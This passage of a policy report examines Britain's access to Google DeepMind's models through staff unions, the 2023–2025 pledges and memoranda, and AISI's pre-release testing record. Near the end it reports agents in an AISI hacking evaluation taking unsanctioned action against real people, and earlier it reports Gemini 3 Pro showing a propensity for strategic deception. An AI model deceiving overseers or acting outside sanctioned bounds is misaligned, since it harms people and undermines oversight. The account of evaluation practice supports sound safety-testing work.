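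Winning recognition might give the staff less than they want. Google says the unions asked to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also calls for collective bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Google now argues that the law limits negotiations to these subjects, and that staff have no right to bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. If Google is right, the committee could not force it to negotiate over work for the Pentagon.

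So far the staff have won changes in how Google treats them, but not in its military contracts. After Liguori's campaign, the company began considering changes to the lifelong ban on criticism, including in existing contracts. In November it also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. The law's purpose had nothing to do with AI, and it would apply to any large employer in Britain.

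A strike might do more. Liguori argues that models like Gemini need constant maintenance and that their makers can't tolerate stoppages. That is plausible, though a strike in London would leave thousands of Google's engineers elsewhere at work. Even a successful strike would be of little use to a government that wants access, because strikers can delay the next Gemini but can't give Britain a copy of it, and a delay would affect British users too. Staff who have risked their careers to keep a model away from two armies also may not want to help another.

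### What a team could rebuild without Google

If a dispute cut Britain off from Gemini and a few hundred of the London staff agreed to build a replacement, they would bring their judgement about which methods work at scale and which failures to expect. A company usually has to waste expensive computing time to learn these things.

Staff who left Google would lose much of what they work with. Google owns the code, the prepared training data and the records of old experiments, and staff who took them could expect to be sued. Much of their experience is with software for Google's own chips, which few others have. They would also lose Google's internal AI models, which by Kavukcuoglu's account already help to build the next ones. They might lose access to some outside models as well, since American rules can block access by nationality, as the bar on foreign employees did in June 2026.

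Compute would be the biggest obstacle. Silver's $1.1 billion is an unusually large sum for a new company, but at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, all of it would buy only 22,000 to 37,000 chips, well short of a frontier cluster, and leave nothing for salaries. Google planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, which at the upper end is about $1.1 billion every two days. This may be why so many of the people who left DeepMind in 2026 joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had clusters running, although the prospect of shares in a company about to go public also attracted them.

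A less ambitious project looks feasible. The team could start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and train it further for British needs, on machines the country already has. It could also train a model from scratch to match a frontier model of 2025, which would cost roughly £130 million in 2027 if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. The Sovereign AI Unit could pay for that out of its £500 million, but it would also need to find the chips and match Google's salaries.

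A free download might be just as good by then, but the team could keep improving its own model after the downloads stopped, and fix any dangerous flaws found in it. Organising this work would take a year or more, so the staff would help least in the first months of a dispute, when a working copy of Gemini would be most useful.

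## The 2023 pledges and the agreements that followed

Neither the staff in London nor Google's machines in British data centres give the British state a right to use or examine Gemini. Any access it has beyond what an ordinary customer can buy depends on what the company agrees to. British ministers began getting promises of such access from AI companies in 2023. Most are only a sentence or two long, so their exact wording matters a lot.

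### What Sunak announced in June 2023

In a speech opening London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The government's transcript, *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), adds only that the access would "help build better evaluations" and give the government a better idea of the good and harm the systems could do.

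The companies could keep their pledge of "early or priority access" by giving officials either one. Early access would let officials examine a model before its public release, while priority access might only put them ahead of other customers for a model already on sale.

Sunak didn't specify which models companies would share, so a company could share a small or old one and withhold its best. He gave no date for the first handover and no minimum time for testing. He also didn't say how deep the testers' access to a model would be or how long the pledge would last.

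It was not even certain who would receive access. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported a week later that the companies would open their models to the British government, but that it was still unclear what they had pledged to share. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, took the offer to be for "UK researchers", which could include universities.

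Some of this vagueness was hard to avoid. AISI did not exist yet, and Sunak had only just put £100 million into the taskforce that grew into it. A government with hardly any testers could not easily have said how many days they needed or which internal states they wanted to read. Three rival companies may also have agreed more readily to one loose sentence than to a detailed schedule.

Earlier in the speech, Sunak praised Google for choosing Britain as the place to bring its AI work together under Demis Hassabis. But he attributed the same promise of access to all three companies, two of which have their headquarters in San Francisco. On paper, at least, Google DeepMind offered its host country the same access as the other two did. Its agreement may have made it easier to win them over, though nothing in the speech shows this.

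### Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met with ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, to discuss testing. Britain, as chair, published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023).

Most of the pledges in this statement come from governments, and nearly all are plans. Governments planned to invest in their own ability to test models, work towards common methods, and share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be available. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to prepare for the next generation of models. The companies accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests, but did not promise to give any government a model.

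The UK government presented the chair's statement as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe. Some reporters credited the summit with more. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four big developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, though Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The chair's statement does not mention any such agreement.

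In the statement, governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after release. A country that hosts a lab could use this wording to claim that role. Britain could do so for Gemini because researchers in London help to develop it, but so could the United States, since much of the work also takes place in California. The statement has no rule for a model developed in two countries, though it encourages governments with "aligned interests" to work together.

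### Seoul

The companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, shows that the commitments are voluntary and are not addressed to any particular government. Governments mainly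 advise. Companies should take governments' views on the thresholds "as appropriate", consider the results of any tests governments run, and share information with them that is too sensitive to publish.

These passages mostly concern a company's "home government", which the text defines as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is the United States. For Google DeepMind, it depends on which organisation made the promise. It is the United States if Google did, because Google has its headquarters in California, and Britain if the London-based lab did. The archived text lists the signatory as Google, but the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" and quotes the lab's general counsel.

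Britain therefore had a weaker claim under the Seoul definition than under the Bletchley phrase, because the Seoul definition gives more weight to where a company has its headquarters than to where its researchers work. Google could still share sensitive information with AISI, since home governments are only one example of the "trusted actors" in the text, but it did not promise to share any particular information at any particular time. Belfield (2025) took up the question the following January in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

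The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the same press release, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### The 2025 memorandum, clause by clause

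Britain and Google DeepMind made their own memorandum of understanding in December 2025. Such a memorandum is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do, usually without legal force. Liz Kendall signed as technology secretary and Demis Hassabis signed for the company. The full text is in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

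The introduction to Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, commits the lab to supporting the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between the two governments. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart set out that deal, which includes plans for AISI and CAISI to work on standards together and exchange staff. Britain's agreement with the lab is therefore written on the assumption that Washington is a friendly partner.

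The part on public services is cautiously worded. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers to government departments, will "explore" a version of Gemini for them, and will "seek to develop" another that follows England's national curriculum. The state could negotiate all of this as a customer.

The science clause is firmer. British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's latest AI tools for research. It names four of them, which Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, describe in more detail:

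- AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Gemini to design algorithms
- AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA
- AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that works as a research collaborator
- WeatherNext, a family of weather forecasting models

The memorandum does not define "priority". It could mean earlier access, a larger allowance, or quicker approval than scientists elsewhere get. The UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as Google DeepMind backs UK*, says that the department and the company "will now work together to determine priority access", so they seem to have signed before agreeing on what it meant. The release also refers to the company's "existing" models, while the memorandum uses the word "latest", which is more likely to cover models released after the signing.

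Hassabis and colleagues write that almost 190,000 researchers in Britain have used AlphaFold. Scientists in other countries can use it too, so Britain benefited greatly from the lab's work without having priority access. Priority access is most valuable when a tool is scarce or expensive to run, which may be true of an agent that works on a problem for days.

The sentence on AISI matters most for access to frontier models. The two sides will do joint research on safety, security and resilience, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". This improves on the 2023 pledge in some ways. It names AISI as the recipient and specifies frontier models, so access to an old or minor model would not be enough. "Technical" suggests more than an ordinary account, perhaps the ability to fine-tune a model or turn off its safeguards, but the memorandum doesn't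 define the word.

Sunak announced "early or priority" access, but the memorandum keeps only "priority". It doesn't mention testing before release, how many days AISI will have, or what the company will tell the testers about a model. Google could give AISI a new Gemini model on the same day as the public, with a bigger usage allowance and an engineer to answer questions, and reasonably call that priority technical access.

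On a more generous reading of the clause, the two sides may have seen no need to write down an arrangement that already worked. Google DeepMind had been testing models with AISI since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). AISI also signed a separate research memorandum with the lab in the same month as the agreement containing the clause. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the memorandum builds on their existing work on model testing. Isaac and Larter say that Google DeepMind will share its "proprietary models, data and ideas" under the memorandum, but AISI mentions only data and ideas.

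The rest of the security section contains promises to exchange more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, and to work together on defending the country's computer systems. Such early warning could be very useful to a government, but the company decides what to pass on, and officials would have trouble noticing what it left out.

Under the memorandum's general terms, the agreement is with Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, and "Google DeepMind" is the memorandum's name for that company. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that does research for the rest of Alphabet, is not a party. The British government therefore got a promise from an American company, although it wanted one from the lab in London. This may be just as well, because Google LLC is more likely to be able to deliver a model.

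The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, or until about December 2028. That should cover several generations of Gemini, and it gives AISI some basis for planning, which Sunak's pledge did not. But it is "voluntary, not legally binding", so Google can stop complying at any time without breaking a contract.

### How the agreements compare

Britain had already signed memoranda with the two San Francisco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic agreed to continue its research with AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. It also offered data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. It says the collaboration with AISI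 "may include", among other things, a new programme for sharing technical information. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* said that the deal "doesn't tie anyone down", including the government, which remained free to buy from Anthropic.

Microsoft made agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the agreements include joint work to test its frontier models. Microsoft and AISI will study how to evaluate dangerous abilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. AISI's own notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, lists the same research topics but doesn't give the terms of the agreement.

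On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the testing body within the American standards agency NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* calls the three companies "leading U.S. AI labs". When Kendall announced the British memorandum five months earlier, she called DeepMind a firm "with roots on both sides of the Atlantic". NIST's label is probably more accurate under the Seoul definition of a home government.

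The announcement does not include the agreements themselves, but it is much more specific than the British memorandum. CAISI will evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across the American government may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

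| Agreement | Access to models | Party for the company | Length | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | No access clause; research with AISI continues | Anthropic | None given | Voluntary, not binding |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | No access clause; possible information-sharing programme | OpenAI | None given | Voluntary, not binding |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI; priority use of science tools | Google LLC, California | 36 months | Voluntary, not binding |
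| AISI and Microsoft, May 2026 | Joint testing work, according to Microsoft | Microsoft | Not announced | Not announced |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release; classified testing possible | The three companies | Not announced | Voluntary, according to press reports |

### Did the lab at home promise more?

Of the three companies in Sunak's speech, Google DeepMind gave Britain the most in its memorandum. The text has a clause on access to frontier models and a fixed term, neither of which appears in the other two. This is some evidence that hosting the lab helps, and it fits the view that a firm with a large British workforce has reasons to please the British government.

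But the difference may have other causes. Google DeepMind signed last, ten months after Anthropic, and by then AISI had more experience of what to ask for. A missing access clause doesn't show that a company gives no access. Anthropic's memorandum has none, yet AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release later that year. The companies may arrange testing privately with AISI and use the public memoranda to advertise everything else.

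The science clause probably reflects Google DeepMind's products more than its location. Google DeepMind specialises in weather models and tools for reading DNA, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered Britain either of these in its memorandum. Hassabis and colleagues also hope that the British partnership will be "a blueprint for other countries". If Google gives a dozen governments priority, British scientists will be ahead of fewer people. Location does matter for one item, the automated materials laboratory that Google DeepMind said it would open in Britain in 2026, which would be harder to withdraw than an account.

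Countries without a frontier lab can get memoranda too, so a memorandum alone is poor evidence of special treatment. In April, the Australian Government (2026) published one with Anthropic that states the two sides' "shared understanding and intent" to work together on the country's AI plan. The access clause is the relevant part of Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind.

That clause looks weaker beside the American agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda under which the American institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Those memoranda were not legally binding either (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind came more than a year later and doesn't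 mention release. By May 2026 Google DeepMind had also agreed to pre-release testing in the United States, so the London lab's clearest public commitment on early access is to the American government.

The comparison isn't quite fair because it is between the text of one agreement and an official announcement of another. AISI may well have better terms in private, but private terms are little help to a minister who wants to hold the company to them publicly.

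### What a breach would cost

Under English law, a contract normally requires both sides to intend legal consequences. All three British memoranda explicitly rule out that intention, so the government could not sue for damages or ask a judge to order Google to hand over a model. The memorandum with Google DeepMind allows for binding agreements alongside it but does not create any.

The government would first have to show a breach. It could hardly do this with Sunak's pledge, because so many arrangements would satisfy it, and the companies promised too little at Bletchley to be in breach of anything. The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, so it can move an inconvenient threshold and still comply.

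The most likely failure under the 2025 memorandum would be hard to prove. Google would probably reduce AISI's access rather than refuse it outright. It might send a model a few days before release instead of a few weeks, or supply a version with the safeguards still on, and say that a tight schedule had left no alternative. AISI's staff would know they had received less than before, but the memorandum would give them no clause to cite.

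In a public quarrel, Google would still lose some of AISI's help with testing, which may draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking that the company can't get elsewhere. It would also annoy a government that buys its software and regulates its business. A quarrel would hurt the government too, because ministers have presented the partnership as a success. They might prefer a poor version of it to announcing that it had failed.

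They also gave up the use of public contracts to reward good behaviour. The memorandum states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates in competitive processes, and the two earlier memoranda contain a shorter version of this clause. Such clauses keep public purchasing fair, but they would make it awkward for a department to favour Google in a contract because it had been generous to AISI, or to penalise it because it hadn't.

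The British texts also give a company no legal reason to refuse if Washington asks it to put American testers first. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do this in September 2026, as Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A company that complied could have broken its pledge to Britain without violating any law.

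The CAISI agreements are voluntary too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls that took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026. Google would have to think about those controls before refusing CAISI access to its models, even if its agreement contained no penalty. AISI belongs to a department with no comparable power over Gemini.

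## Whether the lab at home gave testers more than labs abroad

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so the promises matter only if companies provide models early enough to test. In April 2024 Google DeepMind, the London lab, was the only big developer reported to have let AISI test a model before release. By the end of that year AISI was testing unreleased models from both San Francisco companies. In March 2025 Google put its best model online before AISI had received it.

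### How an AISI test works

The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) reach it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and use their own open-source software, Inspect, to send the tasks and score the answers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that the team chooses its experiments and drafts the report before the connection opens, because there is little time for either afterwards. The team also gives each company and each test a code name, so that people outside the team can't tell which model is involved.

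The quickest tests are long sets of questions, for example on chemistry or biology, which another AI model marks against experts' answers. In other tests the model acts as an agent, using software tools to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Human experts also try to get dangerous help out of the model. The slowest method is a trial comparing what volunteers can do with the model to what they can do with an internet search alone.

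AISI arranges these methods in tiers and moves to the next tier if the results are worrying. The first tier, automated tests, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. The second adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks, and the third can take several more. The 20 business days in the European code of practice would be just enough for the first two tiers at their slowest. AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September, which left time for the first tier at best.

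To find out what a model can really do, the AI Security Institute says, testers need the "helpful-only" version as well as the one the public will get. They also need to be able to switch the filters on and off and to fine-tune the model. Companies don't always agree to all of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an American non-profit's comparison of AI companies, sets out the most that each one gave any outside tester:

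| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Helpful-only version, filters off | Ordinary version, filters off |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks |
| Outside testers named | Yes, including AISI | No |

Google gave testers more time but shallower access, because they had to get around the ordinary version's refusals before measuring its abilities. These figures cover all outside testers, and what AISI had may differ from the maximum.

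AISI tries to report to the developer before the release, and the company then decides what to do. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company's staff compared the outside findings with their own and used them in deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. One group of testers, whom Google doesn't name, found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists concluded that the model was too poor at stealth for this to cause severe harm, and the company released it. The specialists may well have been right, but the testers had no authority over the decision. AISI doesn't claim such authority either, and considers the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

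The state learns something even if the company ignores the advice. According to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and its counterparts abroad.

Testers with API access never have the model's weights, and they often know little about how the company made the model. Charnock and colleagues list information that would help them, such as how much dangerous material was in the training data, how the filters work, and full transcripts of the company's own tests. Sometimes testers get only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, an American group that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. That is much less useful than seeing the results.

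Outside testers may not get quite the same model as the public. Those who tested Gemini 3 Pro worked on a "similar earlier version", and Google itself judged that the differences didn't matter. Even when testing comes before public release, the company may already be using the model. OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff before outside tests finished.

AISI asks companies not to log its test questions, because a developer that kept them could prepare its next model for the tests.

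### Who had complied by April 2024

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Politico reported two months later that only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving AISI access beforehand.

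The companies' explanations had little to do with Britain's merits as a tester. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others mentioned the risk of leaks and product delays. Meta argued that, as an American company, it should have to follow only American rules. Google, which owns DeepMind, is also American, but it had shared a model.

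This is the best evidence that hosting the lab helped. AISI was only a few months old and had little reputation, and the company that cooperated was the one whose researchers worked in the same city. Some of AISI's first senior staff had also come from DeepMind. But the newsletter does not identify the model or specify how long AISI had it.

The advantage didn't last long. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, which moved AISI closer to the other labs. On its blog, AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations with its American counterpart later that year, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Within eight months, then, two of the companies that had held back in April had allowed testing before release.

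The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. This probably made it easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to agree to testing, because one joint test could satisfy both their home government and Britain's. AISI has published no comparable joint test of a Gemini model.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, claiming that the model beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was "experimental", and that it had already run safety tests. TIME reports that by then Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

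When Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested Google's latest Gemini model, Google's spokesperson said only that the model had gone through testing before release (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The article adds that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, so it was new for Google not to say whether either institute had tested this one.

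Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, says in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document in which it referred to "third-party external testers" but did not name them. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a full technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and it published a longer report in late June. PauseAI found no named testers in that report either.

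On 29 August PauseAI's British branch released an open letter from 60 parliamentarians of several parties. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, were among those who signed. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and made three requests, which Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, sets out:

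- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for every future release.
- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and give the dates.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But it also told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release on 25 March.

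Both statements can be true, because the reply doesn't give a date for AISI's checks. The Seoul text also gives Google some leeway. Under it, companies should assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did internally, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It sets no deadline for publishing the results. Even a delay of a few weeks is defensible, since requiring every report to appear on launch day might lead a company to rush its tests.

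Google's position is weaker on another Seoul promise, to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model. For five months it published reports and answered journalists without saying whether AISI had been involved. The "experimental" label is not much of an excuse either, because users can misuse a model just as easily whatever the company calls it.

The label may explain how Google could regard its conduct as normal, though. The Future of Life Institute's figures for outside "pre-deployment" testing refer to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 05-06, apparently for 6 May, six weeks after the public first got the model. If Google counts only the release of the final, generally available version as deployment, testing can count as pre-deployment even after hundreds of millions of people have used the model. The parliamentarians' first request was aimed at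 this way of counting.

The comparison with San Francisco was embarrassing for Britain. AISI had tested o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both made by San Francisco labs, before their release. Only months later, the lab based in Britain released what was arguably the most capable model in the world, and AISI had to wait to test it.

The lab's location did draw criticism to it. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's director in Britain, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group had concentrated on Google because it was close. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. British parliamentarians can embarrass a company with a large London office more easily than one with little or no presence in Britain. Bad publicity may have some effect on a company, but only after the event.

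### From Gemini 3 to Mythos Preview

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. When it released the model on 18 November 2025, it said in Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". The blogger thezvi credited Google with publishing its safety results alongside the model this time, but was disappointed that it still didn't name the institutions that ran the outside tests.

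The letter may have caused the change. It came less than three months before the release, and the memorandum with Britain came three weeks after the release. But the European code of practice had also appeared that summer, and Google may have had more time than in March. Google has not said why it acted differently.

AISI's access to later Gemini models is harder to trace. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes the company's own tests and refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro report for details. It doesn't name an outside tester, though there may have been one. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google then concentrated on its Flash line, starting with 3.5 Flash in May, while the next Pro model stayed in training. So between February and August 2026 AISI had no new Pro model to test before release.

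Meanwhile the AI Security Institute (AISI) was getting models from Anthropic. In November 2025 it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against its users' intentions. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, mattered more to national security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

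AISI doesn't say when it received Mythos Preview. A minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and with Anthropic on Mythos in particular, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. "Engaged" could mean less than a full test, but AISI's detailed results suggest that it had substantial access at some stage.

Early access to a model like this matters more than it did in 2023, because abilities change quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If a company gives AISI a model two months late, AISI loses an appreciable part of its warning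 time.

The table below covers the main models for which there is some public evidence, up to August 2026.

| Model | Release | AISI access | Depth, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Gemini | By April 2024 | Before release | Not known | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Not before release | None before release | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Before release | Joint test with the American institute | AI Security Institute |
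| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Before release | Joint test with the American institute | AI Security Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Only after release | Not known for AISI | TIME |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Before release | Helpful-only version for at least one outside tester | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | A week before release | Early snapshot, through an API | Future of Life Institute |
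| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Before release | Not known for AISI | Pichai |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Before release | Pre-release snapshot | AI Security Institute |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not known | Google names no outside tester | Google |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Before release, according to a minister | Not known | Westminster Brief |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Tested, timing unclear | Hacking tests, including simulated attacks | AI Security Institute |
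| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | May and July 2026 | Not known | Not known | No AISI results on its blog |

### Governments without such a lab

The European Union has stronger formal rights than Britain. Under its code of practice, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find an evaluator after a reasonable effort. They must also give these evaluators enough time, information and access. The code's examples of such access include the model's internal states and the version with the fewest safeguards, roughly what AISI asks for. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't explain when each kind of access is necessary, so a company can still argue for less.

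These rules mainly benefit independent evaluators, who need not work for any government. A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model that poses systemic risk (TNW, 2026), but notice alone doesn't let the Commission test the model. The EU's AI Act also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate models itself and demand access to them. It is unclear how often the office has done so before a release. Still, the EU shows that a government can write early testing into its rules without hosting the headquarters of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

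Japan and Canada have their own safety institutes but, like Britain, rely on voluntary cooperation. How much access the two institutes get is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists only two government bodies, AISI and CAISI, among the outside testers of GPT-5, and only AISI for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI was also the only government body Google named when it released Gemini 3. The Japanese and Canadian institutes may have had private arrangements, but nobody has publicized any, and companies generally like to publicize such arrangements.

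Such countries can get some of the benefit through AISI, which has partnerships with institutes in Canada, France and Australia. It also belongs to an international network, which includes Japan and Canada, whose members have run joint testing exercises. AISI's summary of its 2026 agreement with Australia mentions best practice and research findings. Only its summary of the 2024 agreement with the United States mentions sharing access to models. A partner can therefore learn how to test a model, and perhaps what AISI found, but it still has to get the model from the company.

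Britain seems to get more access than Japan or Canada, but the clearest examples are models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosting Google DeepMind can't directly explain why those companies chose AISI. Canada is also a difficult case for the location theory. Google DeepMind has a research centre there, so if hosting some of the lab's researchers were enough, Canada might get early access to Gemini too.

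### Location, skill, alliance or self-interest

The British government attributes the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access to its skill. In an exchange on national security, also carried by Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access". AISI likewise says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. By late 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

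AISI's skill may explain some of its access. A company that lets AISI attack its safeguards gets expert help finding problems before criminals do, and in September 2025 AISI described ongoing work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. Skill would also explain why the San Francisco companies became more willing to cooperate as AISI grew. But testers become skilled partly by getting models to test, so early access may have contributed as much to AISI's skill as its skill did to access. Skill also can't explain why Google DeepMind cooperated first, when AISI had hardly any track record.

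During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack of this sort, and tightened its security. The incident may test the theory that companies share unguarded models with AISI because they trust its competence. If the theory is right, some of them should now be more cautious.

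Britain's alliance with Washington could explain the joint tests of 2024 and why the British and American bodies appear together on OpenAI's list. It doesn't explain the cases of Canada and Japan, which are also close American allies. Perhaps an alliance only helps a government that already has good testers. Washington's request in September 2026 that American testers go first suggests that Britain's access through the alliance depends on American goodwill.

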